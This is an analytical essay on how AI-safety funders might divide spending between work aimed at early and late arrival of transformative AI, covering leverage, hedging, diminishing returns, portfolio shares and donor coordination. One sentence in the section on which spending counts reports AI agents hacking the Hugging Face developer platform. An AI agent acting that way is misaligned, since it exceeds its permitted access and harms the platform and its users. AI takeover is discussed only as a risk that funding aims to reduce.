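Early work becomes the better choice when its leverage exceeds 2.33, which is 70% divided by 30%. That threshold would be 4 if the chance of early arrival were 20%, and 1 if it were 50%. As before, the share of early work that removes all variance falls as its leverage rises.

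Ord's phrase could also support a true insurance argument. The world may do worse overall if AI arrives early, which would make each unit of good worth more in that case. Suppose everyone else's work achieves 800 units if AI is early and 1,200 if it is late, and value is the logarithm of total units. A small addition is then worth 1.5 times as much in the early case. At a leverage of 2, this raises the value of early work from 0.6 to 0.9, so a funder who is averse to bad outcomes for the world chooses early work, while a risk-neutral one chooses late work. But this adjustment disappears if the only outcomes are survival and extinction.

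### Biosecurity and nuclear work "in case timelines are long"

A vaccine stockpile insures the world against a pandemic but not against AI arriving late, because late arrival isn't a loss and may well leave the world better prepared. When funders defend work on pandemics or nuclear war as a hedge against long timelines, as they sometimes do, the only thing hedged is their own results. Their work aimed at early AI achieves nothing if AI is late, so the stockpile makes their results steadier, which benefits only someone with difference-making risk aversion.

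The grant needs to be good value by the same calculation as any other. Suppose a slow biosecurity programme yields 1.5 units per dollar if AI is late and nothing if it is early. With a 0.7 probability of late AI, its expected yield is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, which beats the 0.9 from early work, so a risk-neutral funder with linear returns should put everything into it. If the programme yields only 1.2 units, its expected yield is 0.84, and the funder should give it nothing. In both cases, it makes no difference that the programme yields returns when early work doesn't.

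Biosecurity and nuclear work can do more good if AI timelines are long, because the catastrophes it aims to prevent have longer to happen before advanced AI arrives. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimate the chance of such a catastrophe over roughly the next century, assuming that neither AI nor a tiny group of people seizes control. MacAskill's figure is 1.5% if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, and 4.5% if that takes until 2045. Taylor's figures are 3% and 5%. If their guesses are right, this work has 1.7 to 3 times as much risk to reduce on the longer timeline, and a funder should count that as extra leverage.

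### Arguments for higher leverage if AI comes early

The post *Timelines to what?* sums up the case for work aimed at early AI in two arguments. It credits both to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also made them in reply to Ord. One is that this work is more neglected. If AI takes longer, more people, including world leaders, will probably turn to the problem, and projects already under way will have time to produce results, so an extra person or dollar will matter less.

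Early work is also easier to target. A funder planning for 2028 probably knows which companies and countries will build powerful AI, roughly how they will build it, and which politicians will be in charge. Planning for 2035 requires much more guesswork. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before his essay. He thinks that by 2035 the leading companies may have changed, and that American export controls may have helped China get ahead in chips by pushing it to build its own industry.

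Greenblatt also thinks that early arrival is riskier and that most safety work does more good where the risk is higher. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* makes a similar argument for people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall. They should expect much of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, with perhaps half of all catastrophes happening in the earliest fifth of possible timelines. But Delaney adds that someone who thinks catastrophe very likely might conclude the opposite, because if humanity survives mainly when it has a long time to prepare, long timelines are where extra effort could succeed.

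Both conclusions follow from a model in which a given effort multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor. If the chance of survival is *s*, a small effort changes it in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is 50%. Suppose survival has a 50% chance if AI is early and a 95% chance if it is late. The same effort then does about five times as much good in the early case. If the chances are instead 5% and 50%, it does about five times as much good in the late case. People who agree that early AI is more dangerous can therefore still disagree about where their work would do more good.

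Early work may also keep some of its value if AI arrives late. A technique for monitoring today's AI systems might still be useful on their successors, and researchers hired for an urgent project gain experience they can use later. Greenblatt expects work for short timelines to transfer to long ones better than the reverse. In the running example, at a leverage of 2, early work becomes the better choice if a dollar of it would do at least 14% as much good as a dollar of late work when AI arrives late. At a leverage of 1, the threshold is 57%.

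Work aimed at early AI can also do harm if AI would otherwise have arrived late. A company might argue that dangerous AI is coming soon anyway and that a careful developer ought to be among the leaders, then make AI arrive sooner by trying to lead. A funder should subtract that harm from the work's expected value.

*Timelines to what?* uses a master's degree in public policy to show how sensitive plans can be to leverage. The degree takes up 2027 and 2028, then makes the graduate 40% more effective from 2029 to the end of 2036. Greenblatt endorsed a rough forecast of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With those weights, the student gives up 15 points of impact while studying and gains 18 afterwards (40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036), so the degree is worthwhile.

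The post then triples the weight of the period before 2029 and divides the weight of the period after 2036 by three. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now gives up 44 points to gain about 17, so it is better to start work at once. The multiplier of 3 comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post warns that its figures may be totally wrong. But starting at once is better whenever the years before 2029 have more than 1.2 times the leverage of the following eight, so anyone considering such a degree still needs to consider whether they do.

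### Arguments for slow projects

Some of the most valuable projects take years to have much effect because their results compound. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building a movement, training students and working up to a senior post in government. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord also cites AI governance, a field Allan Dafoe was trying to found when the two met about ten years ago. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

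Ord used to think it was too late to write another book about catastrophic risk. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to write and publish it and for people to read it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. A five-year project therefore needs to be only 1.25 times as good as an immediate one to make up for that risk.

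The result depends heavily on the forecast. Kokotajlo earlier gave a 63% chance that AI would arrive by January 2033. On that figure, a project that needed until then would have to be 2.7 times as good as an immediate one. A funder who now expects AI even sooner would need a larger advantage.

Ord's calculation covers only the chance of being too late. He points out that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which raises the value of working on them directly today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. If neglect doubles the value of direct work today, his book would have to be 2.5 times as good as that work would have been without the doubling. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

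Delaney gives further reasons to work on longer timelines. Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, such as certain international agreements, has to be done in sequence, so extra money can't speed it up much. Advocates who expect the current American administration to reject AI safety rules may do better to prepare for a later one. Delaney doesn't claim to know how all the considerations balance out.

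### How much work already prepares for early AI

The best use of the next dollar also depends on what other people are doing. Ord thinks governments and society do too little to prepare for AI arriving early. But he believes specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly against it, and he worries that they may have gone further and bet on it. He admits that their full portfolio of work is hard to know. *Timelines to what?* puts 44% of its leverage-adjusted weight on the years before 2029 and leaves open whether the field is far from the right balance.

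One objection to Ord is that much of this work would not help if AI came early. The field puts much more effort into alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) than into slowing AI down, and researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI comes soon. Researchers who study other problems that advanced AI may cause rarely explain how anyone would solve them in two or three years. On this view, delaying AI is the better response to short timelines, because it gives every other project more time.

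The objection resembles what traders call basis risk, the risk that a hedge won't move in line with what it is supposed to protect. An alignment programme funded because of fears of AI in 2028 may produce nothing until 2032, so a count of projects motivated by short timelines could greatly overstate how well prepared the field is. A more useful measure is what each project will have delivered if AI arrives in two years.

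Slowing AI down also doesn't fit neatly into the division between early and late work, because it changes the chance that AI arrives early. In the running example, a policy that lowered that chance from 30% to 20% would cut the expected yield of early work from 0.9 to 0.6 per dollar and raise that of late work from 0.7 to 0.8, making late work the better choice.

### Which timelines suit researchers, and which suit funders

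MacAskill and Taylor point out that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on what happens afterwards. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research, the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and separate two ways of improving the future:

value of takeover work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

value of work on the future = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

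They conclude that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2–10 years, and that work on improving the future has the most leverage if automation takes longer.

For the takeover calculation, they estimate the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. These are the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and then avoiding serious mistakes as people reflect on those values and settle their differences. For 2027, Taylor's figures are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. Her estimate for 2035 is 0.27, which is 29% higher. MacAskill's estimates are much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but his 2035 estimate is also higher, by 54%.

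Both put 2045 well below 2035. (Taylor's listed probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, although the note gives 0.14.) The main reason is who might gain control. Taylor estimates a 10% chance that China gains a decisive advantage over every other country if AI research is automated by 2027, and a 50% chance if it happens in 2045. She thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. The danger from the United States falls over time, because American dominance becomes less likely and a slower transition makes a coup harder. On her figures, the total risk of extreme concentration of power is 24% in 2027, with about 19 points from the United States, and 27% in 2045, with about 25 points from China.

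These estimates could change the choice in the running example. Suppose "late" means 2035, and the threefold leverage of early work counts only how much risk a dollar removes. With Taylor's ratio, a dollar of late work is worth 0.7 × 1.29 = 0.90, the same as early work. With MacAskill's ratio it is worth 1.08, so a risk-neutral funder should choose late work. But the evidence is too weak for a funder to rely on either result. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of their numbers as guesses whose basis they can't spell out, and say that on a different day they might have ranked short timelines highest. Their more durable point is that a funder has to consider how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented.

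The best target also depends on whether someone is offering labour or money. Experienced researchers can start today, and skilled people are likely to be scarcer than funding if timelines are short. MacAskill and Taylor therefore find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field should focus on the earlier dates. Money is harder to use quickly. They doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to recruit and train staff. By 2035, funders could have built up those organisations. If progress is slow enough, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of roughly human-level AI researchers that remain under control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

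MacAskill and Taylor add that people and money can multiply over a longer period. The effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, which would make it two to six times as large after eight years. But growth also makes the field more crowded. Suppose a dollar spent on recruitment and total spending on the problem both grow sixfold. With logarithmic returns, each of the six dollars does a sixth as much good, so the funder gains nothing by waiting. At a curvature of 0.375, the six dollars together do about three times as much good as the original dollar would have done at the start, and at a curvature of 2 they do a sixth as much.

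Work on improving the future achieves nothing if AI takes over first, which is a reason to aim it at timelines where a takeover is less likely. MacAskill and Taylor expect these to be the longer ones, since safety researchers would have more resources and knowledge and institutions would have more warning. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 40% with early AI and 80% with late AI, the same improvement is worth twice as much in the late case. Given the 30% probability of early AI and the 70% probability of late AI, work aimed at early AI would have to improve the future 4.7 times as much per dollar to be as valuable as work aimed at late AI.

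However, today's AI systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to teach human values, so early AI could be safer than a later kind built differently. The AI safety community also has close ties to the leading companies and might have much less influence over a government or Chinese project in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor can't say whether people will be better or worse placed to improve the future by then, and they recommend the later date only tentatively. Greenblatt doubts that improving the future deserves so much of the effort and that longer timelines offer more leverage for it, though he is very uncertain.

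### Keeping options open

Some choices about timelines do resemble hedging, because their value depends on the funder's other plans. One example is doing urgent work first to keep later options open. As Delaney argues, it is easier to move from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones than the other way round. A funder who prepares for AI in 2028 can make a new plan if it hasn't arrived by then, but one who prepares for 2045 can't get the lost years back if AI arrives in 2028.

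Suppose a funder has $50 million now and will receive another $50 million in three years. There is a 30% chance that AI arrives early, which would happen before the second instalment. Returns are logarithmic, and early and late work have equal leverage. If late work can wait without losing value, the second instalment can fund it, so the funder should spend $30 million, or 30% of the total, on early work now. That is 60% of the first instalment, even though early work has only a 30% chance of being useful. If early work had three times the leverage of late work, the whole first instalment should go to it.

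The advantage shrinks for projects that have to start now. If waiting three years halves the value of spending on late work, the early share of the first instalment falls from 60% to 45%. If waiting makes that spending useless, the share falls to 30%. Delay may badly harm doctoral programmes and community building, but a policy report for 2040 probably loses little if its author starts in 2029. Even a funder with no aversion to risk should therefore sort late work by how much it loses from waiting, and start the most urgent part now.

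### Protecting credibility

People who work on AI risk could lose their reputations if AI arrives late. If they become known for predicting a particular year and it passes without incident, the public may dismiss their other warnings too. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027. The scenario *AI 2027* reached a large audience, and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction, though it was meant as an illustration. He fears that if AI arrives in 2035, the people best prepared to help may have lost much of their influence.

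Publishing a range of dates protects against this loss, but may attract less attention than naming a single year. In the running example, suppose a funder divides $100 million equally between early and late work. This would produce an expected 45 units of good from early work and 35 from late work. Naming 2028 as the likely date would create urgency and make the early work 20% more effective, adding 9 units. But if the resulting loss of trust halved the value of late work, that would remove 17.5 units, so publishing a range would be better on expected value alone.

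If naming the year reduced the value of late work by only a fifth, it would remove 7 units and still add 9, so a risk-neutral funder would name the year. Publishing the range would give up 9 units of expected good to protect 7. Like insurance, it would appeal on these grounds only to a funder willing to give up expected good for protection. For a forecaster as uncertain as Ord, a single year would also misrepresent what they believe, which is another reason to publish the range.

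## How a funder's share of total spending changes the split

At a curvature of 1, the best split in the running example is 56% for early work and 44% for late work. That split applies to all the money going to the two lines, which may come from hundreds of funders. The world portfolio is everything that funders and governments spend on the problems in question, and a funder's share is the fraction that funder provides. A funder that provides nearly all the money should follow the 56–44 split, but one that provides a thousandth of it should usually put its whole budget into one line, chosen according to what the others are funding.

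### One charity for a small donor

In *Giving Your All*, a January 1997 Slate article, the economist Steven Landsburg made a well-known case for giving to a single charity. Someone who gives $100 to the aid agency CARE instead of the American Cancer Society has judged that CARE will do more good with it. That gift barely reduces the number of starving children, so the donor's next $100 should go to CARE too. This holds even if the donor is unsure of the judgement, because their best guess hasn't changed. Landsburg contrasted this with investing, where buying one technology stock does much to solve the problem of owning none.

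The mathematics is short. Suppose two charities already have *x* and *y* dollars, and *U*(*x*, *y*) is the expected good they do together. A donor adds Δ*x* to the first and Δ*y* to the second. If both gifts are small compared with what the charities have,

*U*(*x* + Δ*x*, *y* + Δ*y*) ≈ *U*(*x*, *y*) + *a*Δ*x* + *b*Δ*y*

where *a* is the good that one more dollar does at the first charity and *b* the good it does at the second. The sum is highest when the whole gift goes to the charity with the larger number. Any uncertainty about what the charities will achieve is already part of *U*. *The one charity theorem* gives the same proof for any number of charities and adds that an exact tie for first place is overwhelmingly unlikely.

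Landsburg also offered a test. Suppose a donor plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the cancer society tomorrow, then hears that a stranger has just given CARE $100. Few donors would decide that CARE no longer needs their $100. But the stranger's gift helps CARE exactly as much as their own would, so a donor who would still give to CARE after the stranger's gift should not treat their own gift as a reason to switch to the cancer society.

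Salmon objected in *On giving to charity* that Landsburg treats the total a person gives as fixed. Someone who gives $100 to each of five charities might give only $100 in all if they had to choose one. This objection applies somewhat to individuals, but much less to a foundation that has already set its grant budget. If that foundation's share of total spending is small, it also can't cite caution as a reason to split its grants, because the variance of its own results hardly affects the world's outcome.

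The argument fails when the gift is large compared with the recipient. Tomasik (2013) accepts it for big charities that can always use more money, but thinks the opposite holds for small start-ups. The first money may determine whether a project begins, and the first few employees are often much better than the next few. Donors also learn which projects work by trying several, including some that look slightly worse at first. *Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar exception for very large gifts and very small charities.

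Tomasik's exception concerns the donor's share of a project's funding, which can be large even when the donor's share of the world portfolio is tiny. A funder with $1 million may provide 0.1% of the money for early work and the entire budget of a new research group. It can sensibly divide its money among five early projects and give nothing to late work.

Another reason very rich donors have to divide their money is that finding good projects takes time. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion in his own hands would do only 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. If curvature were constant, his guess would imply a value between about 0.10 and 0.17, lower than any of the estimates for research or global health. Low curvature makes sense for a donor who can move between many fields as each fills up.

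### Filling the gap

If strangers had given CARE $1 billion, rather than the $100 in Landsburg's example, the donor might well have done better to support cancer research. Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* illustrates this with Alice, an investor who manages $1 million and wants 70% in stocks and 30% in bonds. Nine other managers with $1 million each plan to buy only stocks, and all ten will share the profits equally. Alice should buy only bonds, even though she prefers a mix that is mostly stocks, because that brings the pool to 90% stocks and 10% bonds, the closest she can get it to 70–30.

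A funder can apply the same reasoning to early and late work. It works out the best division of the world portfolio, including its own money, then subtracts what others spend on each line and fills what is left. If others spend *E* on early work and *L* on late work, the funder's budget is *B*, and the ideal early share is *s*, the funder should give early work

*s*(*E* + *L* + *B*) − *E*

If this is negative, early work should get nothing, and if it exceeds *B*, early work should get the whole budget.

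The table applies the rule to a world portfolio of $1,000 million, where the ideal split is $562.5 million for early work and $437.5 million for late work.

| Funder's budget | Others' early work | Others' late work | Funder gives to early work | Funder gives to late work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $500m | $499m | $1m | 0 |
| $1m | $700m | $299m | 0 | $1m |
| $100m | $500m | $400m | $62.5m | $37.5m |
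| $500m | $400m | $100m | $162.5m | $337.5m |

The two $1 million funders agree about AI but make opposite choices because other funders' spending differs. When others spend $500 million on early work and $499 million on late work, the next dollar does 28.3% more good in early work, and putting the entire $1 million into early work lowers that advantage only to 28.1%. When others spend $700 million on early work and $299 million on late work, the next dollar does 82% more good in late work. A small funder that copied the 56–44 split would achieve about 10% less than it could in the first case and 25% less in the second.

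The $500 million funder gives early work only a third of its budget because others have already put 80% of their money there, even though early work should get more than half of total spending. The right split also depends on the size of the funder's budget. If others were spending $700 million on early work and $299 million on later work, a funder should give to early work only if its own budget exceeded about $245 million.

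A donor who funds only one kind of work can therefore still contribute to a diversified total. A thousand funders with $1 million each could reach the ideal split almost exactly if 562 of them paid only for early work and 438 only for late work. Diversification should be judged by their combined spending, even though any one funder might seem to be betting everything on a single date.

A small funder only needs to know whether the world spends more or less than the ideal share on early work. Both $1 million funders in the table would make the same choice for any ideal early share between 50% and 70%, which includes the 66% that follows from a curvature of 0.375. At 66%, the larger funders' grants would change, with the $100 million funder giving everything to early work and the $500 million funder giving it about $262 million. Beliefs about dates can still reverse a small funder's choice.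 With Ord's 1 in 5 chance of early arrival, the ideal early share at a curvature of 1 is 43%, so the first $1 million should go to late work.

### Who pays for the work

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, probably gives the most complete recent count of philanthropic money for AI safety, though its figures are often best guesses.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
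|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Smaller funders | $15–30m | $50–65m |
| Total | about $550m | about $1,800m |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 73% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Its own figure for 2025, $351 million, would make its share about 70%. The totals may count some dollars twice, since one funder sometimes gives through another. The 2026 column is also partly extrapolated. Longview's $350 million, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's money includes work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, which some donors wouldn't call AI safety.

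Being the largest funder may not let Coefficient Giving plan the field a year ahead. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025, and its largest ever AI safety grant was $160 million, for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. A donor's July estimate of the funding gap would have been out of date by September.

The field used to be so small that an ordinary rich donor could provide most of its funding. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruist funders in 2019. Someone giving $5 million a year would have provided more than half of the 2017 total, and should have considered dividing the money among several lines of work. The same donor would provide about 0.3% of philanthropic spending today, and should probably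 choose one. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation mainly funded training and young research centres when it entered the field, which was then small.

The figures for other catastrophes are patchy, apart from the $150 million or more for biosecurity in Coefficient Giving's 2026 announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million in 2025. Of that, 86% went to AI and 7%, or roughly $2.5 million, to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving's announcement has no separate figure for nuclear risk, and the bulletin covers only AI safety. A funder that wants to count nuclear work as part of late work would have to add up the grants itself.

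### Which spending counts

These shares leave out spending by governments and companies. AI companies pay for safety research on their own models, and governments run public health laboratories, vaccine stockpiles and arms-control agencies. If companies and governments spend another $5 billion a year on AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share is about 15% instead of 56%. If governments spend $5 billion on biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's $150 million is about 3% of the total.

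A funder's best split can depend on which spending it counts. The $500 million funder in the last row of the table provides half the money and gives $162.5 million to early work. Now suppose companies spend $1,000 million on early work that the table left out. Total spending becomes $2,000 million, and the ideal amount for early work becomes $1,125 million. Others already spend $1,400 million on early work, so the funder should give all $500 million to late work, just as a small donor would.

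A sensible rule is to count other people's spending only to the extent that it does what the funder's own money would do. If each dollar a company spends replaces 25 cents of philanthropic money, the extra $1,000 million counts as $250 million, and the funder should give $53 million to early work and $447 million to late work. The right fraction depends on the project. A company's research on monitoring its own models may make an academic grant for the same research unnecessary, but it can't replace an independent audit of that company.

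Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, draws a similar distinction in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Smith asked him about Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse how AI agents had hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July. Berger said such infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Governments have set up AI safety institutes but find it hard to keep staff, and he doesn't think companies should necessarily regulate themselves. He also said Coefficient Giving spends less on American democracy than it might because others already fund so much of that work.

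Some donors count only money from the effective altruism community. This total is easier to calculate, and Simnegar defends using it on the assumption that other spending has a negligible effect by comparison. That assumption can be badly misleading. One of Simnegar's readers had considered funding work to protect democracy for the sake of the long-term future. Effective altruists spend almost nothing on this work, so it looks neglected if only their money is counted, but the world as a whole spends a great deal on it. The reader added that the narrower count might still be useful if people concerned with the long term would support different projects from everyone else.

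A funder can also count money that others will spend later, especially on late work. In the table, other funders spend $500 million on early work and $400 million on late work, and the funder has $100 million. If it expects new donors to add $200 million to late work in a few years, and the delay would do little harm, the total becomes $1,200 million and the ideal amount for early work becomes $675 million. The funder should then give its whole budget to early work, because that brings early work only to $600 million and later donors cannot fill the gap.

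New money on this scale is plausible. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion annually. If 5% of that spending went to AI safety and nothing else changed, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 56% to about 26%. But the listings are still only plans, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, reports that most of the money philanthropists want to spend has to pass through a tiny number of advisers. Funding gaps that donors have promised to fill may therefore still be open when AI arrives.

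### Why Coefficient Giving divides and smaller donors need not

Coefficient Giving's approach fits the rule fairly well. It divides its own budget across areas but thinks smaller donors may reasonably focus on one. It also thinks a broad programme helps it change direction quickly and apply lessons from one field to another. These benefits are larger for an organisation with specialist staff than for someone who makes one gift a year.

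Another reader of Simnegar's post suspected an inconsistency. If the funder divides its money because different values are hard to compare, or because it wants to be sure of achieving something, a person giving $1,000 has the same reasons to divide theirs. The reader seems right about those two reasons, but diminishing returns don't give a small donor a reason to divide. The choice between early and late work depends mainly on dates and diminishing returns, so a small donor can focus on one kind of work without claiming to have settled any question about values.

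The same reader pointed out that the large funder already responds to the rest of the world's spending the way Simnegar wants small donors to respond to the large funder's. Supporters of malaria nets give everything to nets because other people give too little, not because they want every charitable dollar in the world to go to nets. They would stop if nets received enough money.

### Nobody records spending by timeline

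To apply the rule, a funder needs to know how much others spend on early and late work, but there seems to be no public record of this. Ord concedes in the Forethought essay that the full portfolio is hard to know. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across possible timelines, though one newer team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking believes most of its work would be worthwhile even if AI came late. Many grants would also be hard to classify as early or late. For example, a $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI pays for three years of tracking AI progress, which could be useful on either timeline.

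Ord's impression is that the world neglects early arrival, while specialists may neglect late arrival. A small donor would therefore give everything to early work to correct the world's portfolio, but everything to late work to correct the specialists' portfolio. Both gaps can exist if they are in different kinds of work. For instance, few people may be helping government ministries plan for 2028 while many researchers compete to test today's models. "Early work" is then too broad a category, and the donor should compare narrower ones.

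A small funder often needs only a rough idea of how others divide their spending. Suppose a $1 million funder knows that others spend $999 million in total, but thinks early work is equally likely to get $400 million, $500 million or $600 million of it. Averaged over the three cases, the next dollar still does about 28% more good in early work. If the true figure is $600 million, the funder would achieve about 15% less by choosing early work than by choosing late work, but if it is $400 million, the funder would achieve 48% less by choosing late work.

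A donor can also set aside total spending, ask grantmakers for the best early and late projects that still need money, and judge which would do more good. This directly estimates the value of the next dollar. If several well-informed funders have rejected a project, the donor should find out why, because they may have noticed a weakness.

Some funding gaps exist because of grant size. The bulletin's figures imply that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while those on Manifund, an open funding platform, averaged about $26,000. A small donor may find good projects that are too small for a large funder to examine. But an institute that needs a guaranteed income for ten years can't depend on someone with $1 million. If the late work that most needs money requires that kind of guarantee, a small donor can still add to a large funder's grant.

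### When a large funder withdraws

The rule treats other people's spending as fixed, but a large funder may also adjust its grants to fill gaps. Suppose another donor gives $10 million to early work after the $500 million funder in the table has made its plans. Others then spend $410 million on early work and $100 million on late work, and the best division of the new total is $568.1 million for early work and $441.9 million for late work. The large funder therefore cuts its early grants from $162.5 million to $158.1 million and raises its late grants to $341.9 million. Early work ends up with $5.6 million more and late work with $4.4 million more. The totals would have been the same if the donor had given the $10 million to late work.

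Donors call this displacement "funging", from "fungible". It does no harm if both funders want the same division, because the small donor has in effect added $10 million to the large funder's budget. Funging matters when the large funder spends the freed money on something the small donor values less.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes why donors hide their plans from each other. Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will do it, they can spend their own money elsewhere. Each therefore gains by keeping quiet and letting the other pay, but if both wait, the charity may get nothing in time.

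A large funder that always fills a charity's remaining funding gap can also drive small donors away. The economist Nageeb Ali discussed this in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) published. Donors might not react for a couple of years, but eventually they would realise that their gifts made no difference to the charity, and some might then support less effective charities.

One remedy is for the large funder to commit to a fixed percentage of each charity's funding gap, whatever others give. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's money, once paid for 50% of the gap at charities that GiveWell recommended, according to *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*. Within the year, each extra dollar from a small donor therefore raised the charity's funding by a full dollar.

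The percentage is hard to choose. Critics of the 50% policy thought a fair share based on size would be above 80%. Suppose charities need $100 million, Good Ventures has $80 million for them and small donors have $20 million. Under the 50% policy, the charities get $70 million and Good Ventures has $30 million left over. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that individual giving was likely to grow, and would grow less if the foundation paid for everything. In a comment quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, he also explained that the foundation paid in full for projects it thought much better than its other options, and held back only where the options were close. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that the policy is deceptive if the purpose of holding back is to influence other donors.

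Splitting can also delay displacement without preventing it. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging when gaps carry over across years* (2016) points out that a gift this year may shrink next year's gap. If the unfilled part carries over in full, a small donor's dollar reduces next year's gap by a dollar, and the large funder gives 50 cents less. The year after, it gives another 25 cents less, and so on until the reductions offset the whole dollar. Splitting works better for needs that expire, such as this year's salaries.

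In 2016, Good Ventures stopped basing its giving on the size of charities' funding gaps and set a fixed budget instead, according to a note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). A fixed budget lets small donors see what they are adding to, but it can leave a gap open when they give less than expected. The funder may also take their gifts into account when it sets the next budget.

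Displacement works in the other direction when a large funder suddenly gives more, as Coefficient Giving did with its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that Coefficient Giving conceded that the next dollar would do less good than in recent years, and that it would be rational, to some degree, for donors to redirect their gifts. The post advises people who give thousands to keep giving to GiveWell, because its remaining opportunities are still among the best they can find, and people who give millions to help build organisations that could use next year's money well. The author discloses running a fund that might benefit from this advice. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it thinks their money should go elsewhere, which is a simple remedy as long as donors trust GiveWell.

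### Many donors and one gap

Even honest donors can divide their money badly if they all give at the same time. *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors with $10,000 each who like the same two charities, each of which can use only $10,000. If both donors pick a charity at random, they pick the same one half the time. That charity then gets $10,000 more than it can use well, and the other gets nothing. *Philanthropic diversification* makes the same point about large groups of donors who all choose the charity they think is best.

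Suppose 500 funders with $1 million each replace the single $500 million funder in the table. Each sees others spending $400 million on early work and $100 million on late work, and gives everything to late work. Late work ends up with $600 million instead of $437.5 million, and the 500 funders together achieve about 6% less than they could have.

If they gave one after another and could see the earlier gifts, they would avoid the mistake. The first 211 would give to late work, and the rest would divide 56–44 between the two lines. If they have to give at the same time, each can put 32.5% of its own money into early work, as the single large funder would. This is an exception to Landsburg's advice. A small donor loses nothing by concentrating when others' gifts are fixed, but when hundreds of donors follow the same rule at once, the effect is the same as one large funder's decision. It would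 be almost as good for each donor to give everything to one line, choosing early work with a probability of 32.5%, since early work would typically end up within about $10 million of its ideal amount.

Donors can also pool their money. Lightcone Commons, a fund launched in 2026 with money from Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and others, uses a common evaluation process and plans four rounds a year, so later donors can respond to earlier grants. Its first round of about $20 million is about 1% of the year's expected philanthropic spending on AI safety. If a pool grew much larger, all its contributors would be exposed to the errors of one group of evaluators. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that most big funders have long been in the field and few new donors have joined them, so private agreements among existing funders could still cover most of the money.

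### When donors want different splits

A small donor may also disagree with everyone else about the ideal split. One reader of Simnegar's post imagined 100 fund managers with equal budgets, half of whom want only stocks while the other half want an even mix of stocks and bonds. If each manager invests according to their own view, the total is 75% stocks and 25% bonds. If those who want a mix buy only bonds to offset the others, the total is 50–50, which is exactly what they want, and the other group has no influence. The reader thought 75–25 was about right if the two groups were equally likely to be correct.

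Funders who decide last have an advantage, so every funder has a reason to conceal its plans. Suppose two funders have $500 million each, and one thinks 80% of the total should go to early work while the other thinks 40%. If each divides its own money according to its ideal, early work gets 60%. If the second waits and fills the gap, it gives everything to late work, and early work gets 40%. If the first foresees this, it gives everything to early work, and the total is split 50–50. The result would be the same if the first funder wanted 60% or 95%, so it depends on the two budgets and reflects little of what the funders know about AI.

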